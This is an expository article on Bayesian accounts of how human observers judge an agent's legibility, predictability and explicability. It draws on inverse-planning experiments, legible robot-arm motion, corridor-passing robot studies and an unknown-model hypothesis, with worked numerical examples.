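# Measuring how interpretable an agent is to people: Bayesian accounts of explanation and prediction

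## Measuring interpretability by what an observer comes to believe

In research on how people work with robots and other AI systems, interpretability is the degree to which a person can infer what an agent is trying to achieve, predict its next actions, and fit its behaviour to some idea they have of it. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, from a robot arm to a language model. Cognitive scientists and roboticists model the person as an observer who starts with beliefs about the agent and revises them as evidence comes in. They then measure interpretability as a probability taken from those beliefs. In AI, the word also commonly refers to the study of a neural network's internal workings, which a researcher could complete without the network's users being able to predict what it will do.

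Because the measure depends on an observer's beliefs, interpretability is a property of the agent and observer together, and the same robot can be clear to one person and opaque to another. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about robots that plan with people in mind, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that the person's role also matters. An engineer debugging a system will tolerate technical detail that a passer-by or a teammate would not. In their example, a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. They also note that surprising behavior isn't necessarily wrong. A toddler who plays the best move on a chessboard baffles adults because the move doesn't fit what they believe about toddlers.

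### Beliefs about an agent, and how they change

The agent model is whatever generates the agent's behaviour: its goal, the costs it tries to keep down, its abilities and its beliefs. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the agent's actual model from the observer's idea of it. The two can differ in any respect. For example, an office manager who wrongly believes that a delivery robot can open doors will find its long route around the building very odd.

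Usually the observer has several ideas about the agent and is unsure which is right. Each one is a hypothesis, and the probability the observer gives it before seeing anything is its prior. Then the agent starts to move. The part of its behaviour seen so far, say the first five steps of a route, is the behaviour prefix. For each hypothesis there is some probability that an agent of that kind would have produced exactly this prefix, and this probability is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

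P(model | behaviour) = P(behaviour | model) × P(model) / P(behaviour)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's probability for the hypothesis after seeing the behaviour. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one. When the agent takes more steps, the observer uses the current posterior as the new prior.

The hard part is the likelihood. Where would anyone get the probability that a robot heading for the coffee machine takes these five steps? One could record thousands of coffee runs and count, but a person who meets a new robot in a new building has no such record and still forms an opinion within seconds. The usual answer is to assume that agents tend to reach their goals cheaply, with some slack. This assumption is called noisy rationality, and its standard form is

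P(behaviour | model) ∝ exp(−beta × cost)

where the cost (distance, time, energy) is what the behaviour would cost an agent of that kind, and beta is a number from zero upwards that sets how strictly the agent economises. With beta = 0 the exponential equals 1 whatever the cost. Every course of action is then equally likely, as if the agent moved at random, and watching it reveals nothing about its goal. With a very large beta only the cheapest courses of action keep any real probability, so a single wasted step is nearly enough to sink a hypothesis. In between, each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e to the power beta.

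Calculating the likelihood of a prefix takes one more step, because an unfinished route has no total cost yet. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) explains that this likelihood is the sum of the likelihoods of all the ways the agent could complete the prefix. For a coffee-fetching robot, a prefix that leaves many low-cost routes to the coffee machine is therefore likely.

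Suppose an observer thinks an office robot is fetching either coffee or mail, and gives each a prior of 0.5. The robot's first steps add nothing to its route if it wants coffee, but make the route 2 units longer if it wants mail. Assume the two errands are otherwise alike, so that the constants hidden in the "∝" sign cancel. The ratio of the likelihoods for coffee and mail is then 1 to exp(−2 × beta). With beta = 1, exp(−2 × beta) is about 0.135, and the observer's posterior for coffee is 1 / 1.135, or about 0.88. If the observer expects a sloppier robot, with beta = 0.1, exp(−2 × beta) is about 0.82 and the posterior is 1 / 1.82, or about 0.55, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the same steps.

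The prior does as much work as beta. Take a second observer, who has seen this robot carry mail nine times out of ten and so starts with only 0.1 on coffee:

| Beta | Posterior for coffee, prior 0.5 | Posterior for coffee, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The robot does the same thing in every cell. A designer who wants to know whether its route is clear has to know, or guess, who is watching. Beta is especially hard to guess because, as Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge, it covers both how loosely the agent chooses and how well the observer can tell a good plan from a slightly worse one. A low beta might describe a careless robot, or an efficient one watched by someone who is bad at comparing routes.

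### Inverse planning, and how well it fits people

This is important for people only if they reason in something like this way. The classic evidence that they do comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goal or beliefs by asking which of them would have made the observed actions likely, whereas planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it.

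Baker and colleagues showed participants small circles moving across a grid 17 squares wide, with a wall in the way and three possible goals marked A, B and C. They told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Their model of the agent gave a penalty of 1 for a straight step or for standing still, and the square root of 2 for a diagonal step, so a rational agent would keep moving by the shortest path. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that each stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete trips by the same alien and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. To model those predictions, Baker and colleagues weighted the probability of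 each route under each possible goal by the posterior for that goal, then added up the results.

In one comparison from the first experiment, an alien walks around the end of a wall. If the wall is solid, the path is equally good for reaching A and B, and people rated the two about the same. If the wall has a gap that would have been a shortcut to B, the same path makes B a much less likely goal. People's ratings for B fell accordingly, so they were taking into account a route the alien could have taken but didn't.

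Baker and colleagues compared four models of the observer. Three used inverse planning and differed in the goals they allowed: one fixed goal, a goal that may change along the way, or a final goal with a possible stop before it. The fourth was a crude heuristic that used only the last move and favoured whatever the alien had just moved towards. The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model's output and people's average ratings.

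| Model of the observer | Goal, judged while watching | Goal, judged afterwards | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.97 is remarkable for a psychology experiment, but in the first experiment the heuristic in the bottom row, which uses only the latest move, came within 0.01 of the best model. In most of the clips an alien went fairly directly to one place, and the two models gave nearly the same answer. They differed on a small set of clips with a gap in the wall, at moments when the latest moves suited A and B equally well. If the alien had earlier passed up the gap, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the heuristic gave the two about equal scores. So that experiment's evidence that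 people weigh the whole path rests on rather few clips. The third experiment is more convincing, because even an extended version of the heuristic reached a correlation of only 0.54, against 0.96 for the best model.

No single inverse-planning model fit best in every experiment, either. The model that allowed the goal to change fit best in the first two experiments but poorly in the third, where people had seen the same alien make the same detour from several starting points and concluded that it meant to stop there. Bayes' rule can only assign probability to the hypotheses a modeler has included, and the hypotheses people consider seem to depend on the task.

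The best-fitting beta also varied widely. It was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low value: the instructions in the second experiment mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, and judging in retrospect may be harder. They attribute the high value to less noisy paths. These explanations are sensible, but they came after the fact. If the scales were comparable, going from 0.5 to 5 in the coffee example would raise the observer's posterior from 0.73 to above 0.999. Using a beta from one experiment to predict how people will read a robot in another setting is therefore risky.

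A smaller caution is that the correlations are with the average ratings of a group drawn from MIT's subject pool, and an average can look much more Bayesian than any person in the group. Another is that a high correlation means ratings rise and fall with the model's probabilities, but the two need not be equal. Baker and colleagues also assumed in their models that participants thought of cost as distance and expected the aliens' moves to work as intended. They thought this plausible, but wrote that future research should test it.

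### What an observer may want to know

In the maze experiments, the experimenters assured participants that the alien was intelligent and had a goal, which made the participants' task easier. Someone who shares a corridor with a delivery robot gets no such assurance and may have three questions about it.

- What is it after? The measure is legibility, the probability the observer gives to the agent's true goal, or to some other true feature of it, after seeing the behaviour prefix.
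- What will it do next? The measure is predictability, the probability the observer gives to what the agent will in fact do.
- Do I understand this agent at all? The measure is explicability, the probability that the agent is one of the kinds the observer had in mind and not something unknown.

Being able to answer one question about an agent may not help an observer answer another. For example, a person can be certain that the robot is going for coffee and still step into its path, because there are two equally short ways round the desk and the person doesn't know which one it will take.

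An agent's designers can help the observer by changing the agent's behaviour or by explaining it. They might have a robot take a route that suits only one goal, or a route that people expect, though this usually takes extra steps. Or they can leave the behaviour alone and add an explanation of the agent's goal, costs or abilities. In Bayesian terms, changing the behaviour gives the observer different evidence, while an explanation can change the hypotheses they use to interpret it. Sreedharan and colleagues treat both as ways to address a mismatch between the robot's model of itself and the person's model of it. For a system with no route to watch, such as a language model, researchers often test an explanation by its simulatability, which is how accurately an observer predicts the system's outputs with and without the explanation.

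### The assumption underneath

All of these measures assume that people's judgements shift in the direction Bayes' rule gives and by roughly the right amount, though not that people explicitly do the calculation. Evidence from well beyond the mazes supports part of this assumption. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe the idea that agents seek large rewards at small cost as a long-standing principle of intuitive psychology, and cite evidence that children reason this way about other people by the age of five. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes probabilistic models as still the dominant formal account of how people reason about other minds, and uses the same exponential form for an agent's choices.

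They also point out that such models do not explain how a person puts together a suitable model on meeting something new. Each one describes reasoning about a particular agent doing a particular task, and a researcher has already built in the relevant facts, such as that nobody can walk through walls. For unfamiliar machines, putting together the model may be the main problem. Sreedharan and colleagues add another simplification when designing agents. They assume that observers do not expect the agent to adapt its behaviour to them, which avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. But they concede that a person who knows a robot is trying to be clear may forgive a detour that would otherwise look like a fault.

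The maze studies support the assumption for simple movements by creatures that people have been told are intelligent. The assumption may not hold for a robot arm, a driving program or a language model that describes its own reasoning. The eight cases that follow test it in settings like these.

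## A robot arm and a corridor robot that reveal their goals by moving

A person watching a robot arm reach for one of two cups that stand close together can reason in two directions. They can predict the movement if they know which cup is the goal, or try to infer the goal from the movement if they don't. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined a property of motion for each direction. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect given the goal, so it maximises P(motion | goal). Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, so it maximises P(goal | motion). Both definitions assume noisy rationality, meaning that the observer expects efficient movements more than inefficient ones.

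In everyday speech the two words are nearly synonyms, and it would be convenient if one movement could always maximise both. Often it can't.

### Why the expected path can be ambiguous

Suppose the arm is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cup. The arm could start by moving straight toward the cup or by curving out to the right. The likelihoods in this table are invented to illustrate the relevant pattern.

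| Start of the movement | Likelihood if the goal is the right cup | Likelihood if the goal is the left cup | Posterior for the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Curved to the right | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

An observer who knows the goal should expect the straight movement, which is four times as likely as the curve. But an arm reaching for the left cup would start out in much the same way, so the straight movement is weak evidence of the goal. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of the true goal is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.57. Few people would predict the curve, but an arm reaching for the left cup would be very unlikely to make it, so the posterior after seeing the curve is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91.

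With equal priors, the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not on their absolute sizes.

Predictability and legibility do not conflict when an efficient path to one goal would be a very inefficient path to the others. If the cups stood at opposite ends of a long table, reaching straight for one would be both the most predictable and the most legible motion.

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that the two properties can contradict each other. The researchers showed people videos of three characters moving, one of them a robot. To measure legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they felt sure of the character's goal.

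### A score that rewards early disclosure

To generate legible motion, a robot needs a number it can improve. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, also from 2013, start from the observer's belief at each moment. For each possible goal, the modelled observer adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and compares the total with the cheapest path from the start. (This uses only the cheapest completion of the behaviour prefix, as a shortcut for summing over all of them.) The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the arm has, so it cancels, and what remains is

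P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(V(start) − V(now)) × P(goal)

where V is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from a given position. The observer therefore judges a goal by how much closer, in cost, the arm has come to it. If the remaining cost has fallen by 3 for the right cup and by 1 for the left, the ratio is e squared, about 7.4 to 1, and with equal priors the posterior for the right cup is 0.88.

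The legibility score is an average of the posterior for the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for f(t) is the time remaining, T − t. If a reach lasts four seconds and we check the posterior once a second, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Raising the posterior by 0.4 at the first check adds 0.16 to the score, while the same rise at the last check adds only 0.04. Later rises should count less because the goal is obvious near the end of almost any reach, and the information comes too late to use.

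The planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. With two cups side by side, the path bulges outwards, away from the cup the arm isn't reaching for.

Fisac and colleagues instead studied plans that become predictable after a few steps. The observer may already know the robot's goal and want to know how the robot will reach it. They measure predictability as the probability an observer would assign to the rest of the plan after seeing its first few actions. Say a robot has several parts to collect in any order. If the shortest opening leaves two equally good ways to finish, an observer can assign the right one a probability of only about 0.5. A slightly longer opening might leave a single sensible order, which the observer could foresee almost with certainty. The robot accepts a more surprising opening to make the rest of the plan easier to anticipate.

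### Filling tea orders beside the arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues asked 18 people to fill tea orders alongside a two-armed robot, rather than watch videos. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Participants couldn't sensibly start until they had worked out which cup the robot was reaching for.

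Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they had nothing to guess on the second and fourth orders. The first order was easy to predict because the front cups stood well apart. The third was harder because the back cups were closer together and further from the robot.

Each participant did the task three times, once each with predictable, legible and functional motion. What the researchers called functional motion came from a standard planner that searches randomly for any collision-free path. All the movements took the same amount of time.

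The main measure was coordination time, from when the robot started moving until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredient. On the third order, legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, coordination times for legible and predictable motion did not differ, as the Bayesian account implies when the straight path already points to one cup.

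The 33% comes from a situation that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose. The gap between functional motion and the other kinds of motion reflects a bad case rather than an average one. The random planner produces a different path on each run, and the researchers picked the least legible path from a small set to show what can go wrong when a planner ignores the observer.

The time saved didn't fully carry over to the whole task. Fifteen participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some people identified the cup early and started, then hesitated and looked back at the robot, apparently because they were still unsure.

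One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order in all three test rounds. In his last round, his coordination time was minimal even though the robot used functional motion. He already had a strong prior about which cup came next, so the arm's confusing motion hardly slowed him down.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion overall. Ratings of fluency, trust and similar qualities also favored it, but not significantly. Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, although by definition it departs from the expected path. Ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", and some misremembered the predictable motion as heading for the wrong cup at first.

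Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising by treating whichever motion had helped them as the one they would have expected. To check, they showed videos to 16 people online who did not have to guess a cup, and asked which motion better matched their expectation. These people chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. A questionnaire given after a joint task is therefore a poor way to measure P(motion | goal), because people's memory of what they expected depends on how well the task went.

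### Passing a robot in a corridor

At the tea counter, the robot's movements didn't depend on what the person did. Two people walking past each other in a corridor have to adjust to each other. Each needs to know on which side to pass and cares little about where the other will end up. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) ran two laboratory studies, with 45 people each, to test whether a robot should signal its destination or the side on which it will pass.

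Their model of the pedestrian has the same exponential form as before:

P(intent | path) = exp(−C(path, intent) / λ) / sum over all intents of exp(−C(path, intent) / λ)

C is the cost of reaching an intended target by the observed path, and λ, which equals 1/beta, represents the pedestrian's inattention. The more distracted the pedestrian, the closer their belief stays to an even split over the intents. They may therefore remain unsure of the robot's intent because they are reading their phone, even if the robot moves with perfect precision.

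Goyal and colleagues built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. Participants walked up and down placing stickers on an easel at each end, while a slow wheeled robot (0.33 metres per second) always travelled the other way, so that every trip led to a head-on meeting. Each participant met five versions of the robot, all based on the same planner:

- A version signalling its destination made it as clear as possible which end of the corridor it was heading for.
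- A version signalling a fixed side steered towards an artificial target to the left or right of its destination. The researchers chose the side at random beforehand.
- A version signalling an adaptive side did the same, but first inferred from the person's path which side they seemed to prefer, and took the other.
- A version called Social Momentum worked from the way the two walkers were turning around each other, and reinforced whichever passing side was emerging.
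- A version with no signal just avoided collisions and made progress.

The table gives average ratings on nine-point scales and two measures calculated from the recorded movements. The clear-passing time is how long before their closest approach the pair were already on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. The last column gives the robot's share of the avoidance.

| Robot | Competence | Discomfort | Clear-passing time (seconds) | Robot's share of avoidance |
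|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Signalling the destination did not help, and on some measures it was worse than no signal. Heading straight for one end of a corridor already shows as clearly as possible that the robot is not going to the other end, so predictable and legible motion coincide and the signal added no information. The extra reward for heading towards the goal presumably only made the robot less likely to step aside. Participants complained that it "ignored my location".

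Goyal and colleagues used participants' average acceleration as a sign of how abruptly they had to adjust their walking. It was lower with all three passing-side robots than with the destination robot or the robot with no signal. But participants rated only the two robots that adapted to them as more competent than the rest, and the fixed-side robot scored exactly the same as the one with no signal.

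When participants were asked whether they could quickly tell "where the robot wants to go", their answers did not differ significantly across the five. The question was probably a bad fit, since anyone could see that the robot was going to the other end. Goyal and colleagues afterwards calculated the clear-passing time as a substitute, and took a longer time as a sign that the person had understood the robot's intention sooner.

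That reading is open to doubt because the measure uses positions and speeds, not beliefs. A robot that swerves early puts the pair on a clear course even if the person hasn't noticed anything. The robots that people liked best also did the most avoiding, so people may have liked them for getting out of the way. The fixed-side robot is the best evidence that signalling itself matters. In most encounters (69%), the pair passed on the same customary side, but the fixed-side robot chose its side at random and so followed the custom only about half the time. People still walked more smoothly around it than around the robot with no signal. But it also took on somewhat more of the avoidance (0.18 against 0.14), so the design can't fully separate the effect of signalling clearly from the effect of making way.

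### When the pedestrian isn't paying attention

Goyal and colleagues recruited 45 new people for the second study. While they walked, the participants listened to an audio passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone. They met three of the robots: Social Momentum, the adaptive-side robot and the one with no signal. The researchers reused the data from the first study for the undistracted comparison.

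The distraction raised average ratings of mental demand from 4.14 to 8.58 on a 21-point scale and slowed walking from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second. Distracted participants no longer rated any robot as better than another, but their acceleration was still significantly lower next to Social Momentum than next to the robot with no signal. Clear-passing times were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 for no signal.

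The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. The benefit was similar in both groups, though with 45 people in each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers suggest that distracted pedestrians respond to simple motion cues at the edge of their attention without forming an opinion about them, which would explain why the movements differed but the ratings didn't.

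The researchers varied how distracted people were but left testing different values of λ to future work. The parameter may also miss something. A less attentive observer should take longer to read the robot's intention, but all three clear-passing times were longer under distraction than in the first study, which on the researchers' reading would mean that people understood the robot sooner. Slower walking may explain part of this, and distracted people may also have kept further away to be safe. Either way, the result is another reason not to treat clear-passing time as a direct measure of what someone believes. The robot also moved at only a third of walking pace, so misreading it had few consequences.

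### How far a detour should go

The early planners also assumed an observer who sees everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, replaced that observer with a person who watches from a particular place. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, also let the robot disappear from view. Their planner tracks what the person has seen and would infer from it, so a robot could choose a route because part of it is visible. The robot's goal may also change along the way. Grizou describes work with Baptiste Busch and others in which a robot learns by trial and error and is rewarded for finishing a joint task quickly. A partner who recognises the robot's intention sooner can start sooner, so the reward indirectly favours legible motion. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility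 with Off-the-shelf Planners*, produce legible sequences of actions with standard planning software. In their benchmarks, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and balancing the two required an extra factor.

The 2013 legibility score has no such balance, and this is the most serious objection to it. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in a scene with two goals, pushing the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so the optimiser has no stopping point and the motion can become arbitrarily strange. This happens because the term for the path so far cancels out of the formula for the observer's belief. The belief then depends only on how the goals compare with each other, even if the path is a terrible way to reach either. In the two-cup example, a wild loop with a likelihood of 0.0001 under the right cup and 0.000001 under the left would give the right cup a posterior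 of 0.99, higher than the sensible curve would. A real person would more likely think that the arm was broken. In the tea study, people who saw functional motion said that the robot was searching, or that it had "tricked" them, when it was only following a badly chosen random path.

As a remedy, Dragan and Srinivasa propose maximising legibility only among paths whose cost stays below a cap. Once a path reaches the cap, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of the cost from the legibility score. They tested the idea on people recruited online, who gave 297 usable responses. Each person watched one of seven slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped the video when they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. One video showed the predictable path, and the others used caps from 10 to 320 in the units of the cost function. Correct answers earned more points the earlier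 they came, and wrong ones earned nothing.

Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored better than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at 40. The researchers had expected scores to fall beyond that point, but they stayed about level. People's individual answers showed that with very high caps they either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the score captured little about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 90 people to guess the goal after seeing only the first half of each path. Accuracy and confidence were higher with the cap at 40 than with the predictable path or the cap at 320. The higher the cap, the more people tended to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

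The figure of 40 applies to one simple scene and one definition of cost, so a designer would have to find the cap for a different robot by testing it on people. The cap keeps the robot away from movements that would make a person think "neither", but the modelled observer still has only two hypotheses, and neither of them represents that conclusion. An explicit unknown-model hypothesis adds the missing option.

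## An office robot whose observer may be wrong about it

A robot assistant sets off across an office while the floor manager watches to check that it is working properly. From past experience, she thinks it delivers either coffee or mail, but she knows it may have other jobs she hasn't thought of. Sreedharan and colleagues built their unified account of explicability, legibility and predictability around this scene. To limit the robot's options, they made the office a simple grid on which the robot can move down, left or right but never up, and never enters the same cell twice.

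The robot is in fact after coffee, and they consider four ways it could start:

- Path P1 begins a shortest route to the coffee that is also a good way to reach the mail.
- Path P2 begins a shortest route to the coffee and points to that errand alone.
- Path P3 is a poor start for either errand, but after five steps it leaves one obvious way to continue, down a corridor.
- Path P4 is a very long way round to the coffee. It takes the robot past the point from which it could still reach the mail, because it can't go back up.

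An observer who considers only coffee and mail must conclude from P4 that the robot wants coffee. The 2013 definition of legibility would therefore rank P4 above the more sensible P2. A real floor manager might suspect instead that the robot was going to empty the trash, or that it had broken down.

### A hypothesis for everything else

Sreedharan and colleagues give the observer one more hypothesis, that the robot's true model is none of those she has in mind (her "explicit models"). They call this the unknown-model hypothesis, M0.

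Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for M0. The manager can work out how a coffee-fetching robot would move, but she can't do that for a purpose she has never imagined. The formulation therefore gives every possible behaviour the same small probability under M0, as if the robot moved at random (noisy rationality with beta = 0). M0 then becomes less probable when an explicit model gave the observed behaviour a high probability, and more probable when none did. This works even if the manager doesn't believe that the robot really is random. The formulation also assumes that people start with a smaller prior for M0 than for the explicit models.

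All three measures are computed from the same beliefs. Explicability is 1 − P(M0 | prefix), which equals the total posterior of the explicit models. Legibility is the total posterior of only those explicit models that share the robot's true goal, and predictability is P(continuation | prefix).

(Sreedharan and colleagues define each score as proportional to these quantities. Taking the constant as 1 makes the scores probabilities.)

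A robot can plan for any of the three by choosing, from the behaviours it is able to carry out, the one with the lowest total penalty. For explicability the penalty is

sum over steps i of α(i) × P(M0 | first i steps)

where α(i) is a weight for how much the observer's belief after step i matters. The other two measures use the same sum, with 1 minus the relevant probability in place of P(M0 | first i steps). Finding the best behaviour is harder than ordinary route planning. For predictability, the penalty at an early step depends on where the robot eventually goes, so a planner can't add up the penalties until it has a complete route.

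### Two paths that are equally explicable

The appendix to the 2020 preprint contains a worked example based on two maps that Sreedharan and colleagues used in a user study. Arrows in some cells of these maps restrict the robot further. There are two feasible routes for coffee, two for mail and about 23 for a robot that wanders at random. Each route therefore has probability 0.5 under its own errand and about 0.0435 under M0. The priors are 0.445 for coffee, 0.445 for mail and 0.01 for M0.

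On one map, the robot's first five steps fit both errands. A wandering robot could complete the path from there in nine ways, so the likelihood of those steps under M0 is nine times 0.0435, or about 0.391. On the other map, the first five steps fit only the coffee errand, and the path can be completed in five ways, so the likelihood is 0.2175.

| | Start that suits both errands | Start that suits only coffee |
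|---|---|---|
| Coffee, prior × likelihood | 0.2225 | 0.2225 |
| Mail, prior × likelihood | 0.2225 | 0 |
| M0, prior × likelihood | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |
| Explicability | 0.9912 | 0.9903 |
| Posterior for coffee | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The printed priors add up to 0.90 rather than 1, which looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the posteriors, because rescaling the priors multiplies every product in the table by the same factor, which cancels when we divide.

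The two starts have almost the same explicability, although the observer knows the errand in one case and can do no better than chance at guessing it in the other. Explicability measures only whether she has some explanation for what she sees, even if she has several or they are all wrong.

### What M0 does to a detour

The appendix doesn't cover a detour like P4, but we can add one with invented figures. Suppose the detour has a likelihood of 0.0001 under coffee, because an efficient robot would hardly ever take it, and 0 under mail. Under M0 its likelihood is 0.0435, the same as any other route's. Let the priors be 0.495 each for coffee and mail, and 0.01 for M0.

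If we leave M0 out, coffee is the only hypothesis that allows the detour, so its posterior is 1. With M0 included, the product for coffee is 0.495 × 0.0001 = 0.0000495 and the product for M0 is 0.01 × 0.0435 = 0.000435. The posterior for coffee falls to 0.0000495 / 0.0004845, or about 0.10, and an observer who started with a 1% suspicion that she doesn't understand the robot is now about 90% sure of it.

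The result depends heavily on how strong that suspicion was. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors on M0, with the remaining probability split evenly between coffee and mail.

| Prior for M0 | Posterior for coffee after the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

M0 removes the main defect of the 2013 legibility score, which rewarded ever stranger movements and so needed a cap on cost. As a movement gets stranger, it becomes less likely under the true goal as well as the wrong ones. Eventually M0 gains more probability than the wrong goals lose, which lowers the probability of the true goal. But instead of choosing a cap, the designer now has to guess how ready people are to think they have misjudged the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues assumed the value of 0.01 in their example rather than measuring it.

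Persiani and Hellström's planner calculates legibility within the model that it attributes to the observer, which may be wrong about the robot's abilities. Allowing for this error isn't enough, because the observer still has a closed list of goals whose probabilities add up to 1. The observer therefore has to treat even a bizarre plan as evidence for a goal on the list.

With M0 in the set, legibility can never exceed explicability. Legibility is the sum of the posteriors of the explicit models that have the true goal, while explicability is the sum over all the explicit models. The second sum includes every term in the first, and no term is negative. Hence, in the words of Sreedharan and colleagues, "Inexplicable plans are also illegible." For the detour, both measures are 0.10. An explicable plan can still be illegible, like the start that suits both errands. If none of the observer's explicit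 models has the true goal, legibility is zero whatever the robot does.

### A slip in the predictability formula

As in Baker and colleagues' account of the maze predictions, the observer should weight each model's prediction by the model's posterior:

P(continuation | prefix) = sum over models M of P(continuation | prefix, M) × P(M | prefix)

In both the preprint and the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues print the last factor as P(M), the prior. Bayes' rule requires the posterior, because the observer has already seen the prefix. The prior and posterior are the same if she holds only one model, but they can differ greatly if she holds several, and M0 makes the problem worse.

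Suppose that after the five steps of P3, the odd start that leads to a corridor, the posterior for M0 has risen to 0.9. Both explicit models predict the corridor with certainty, while M0 gives each of the five physically possible continuations a probability of 0.2. Weighting the models by their priors, with 0.01 on M0, gives the corridor a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.99. Weighting them by their posteriors gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

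This affects an example in the preprint, where Sreedharan and colleagues describe P3 as highly predictable even though it is neither explicable nor legible. That is right if the corridor is the only way forward, because then even a robot moving at random has to take it. If there are other routes, an observer who has rejected her explanations cannot predict which one the robot will choose. They also expect M0 to have less influence on predictability than on the other measures, because it treats all continuations alike. With the correct weights, this is true only while M0 remains improbable.

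### Explicability as distance from an expected plan

Before M0, researchers usually measured explicability by comparing the robot's plan with the nearest plan the observer would have expected. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe several ways to measure the distance. One divides the number of distinct actions that the two plans share by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from 1. If the manager expects three actions and the robot performs those three plus one more, the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. This measure ignores order, so a robot that performed all the expected actions in an absurd order would still have a distance of 0. Other measures compare the situations that the two plans pass through, or how each action makes the next possible. Since nobody knows which of these differences people care about, researchers can ask people to rate plans and fit a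 weighted combination of the measures to the ratings.

Another method scores inexplicability without modeling the observer's expectations. People label each action with the subtask it seems to serve, and a program learns to predict the labels. The score is the share of actions without a label. The survey *Explicability?* (2018) objects that this arguably conflates explicability with predictability.

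Whichever distance is used, a plan can become less explicable as it goes on. In the book's example, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator, which is baffling even though everything before it made sense. A planner therefore can't just choose the plan with the most explicable opening, and it has to keep searching after it finds its first solution.

The older definition follows from the Bayesian one if the observer has a single explicit model besides M0 and judges only complete plans. M0 gives every plan the same likelihood, so one plan is more explicable than another exactly when it is more likely under the explicit model. If the observer expects only the lowest-cost plans, every other plan has a likelihood of zero, so a plan is either explicable or not. If she allows for noisy rationality, explicability falls as the plan's extra cost rises. This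 matches the older distance measure, with the extra cost as the distance.

The earlier definitions of the other measures need stronger assumptions. The 2013 version of legibility and the earlier version of predictability both require M0 to have a prior of zero. This version of legibility also requires the observer's hypotheses to include the true goal and to differ only in their goals. The earlier version of predictability also requires her to hold a single, correct model of the robot. Accepting an odd opening to make the rest of the plan foreseeable corresponds to setting every weight α(i) to zero except the one for the step at which the opening ends.

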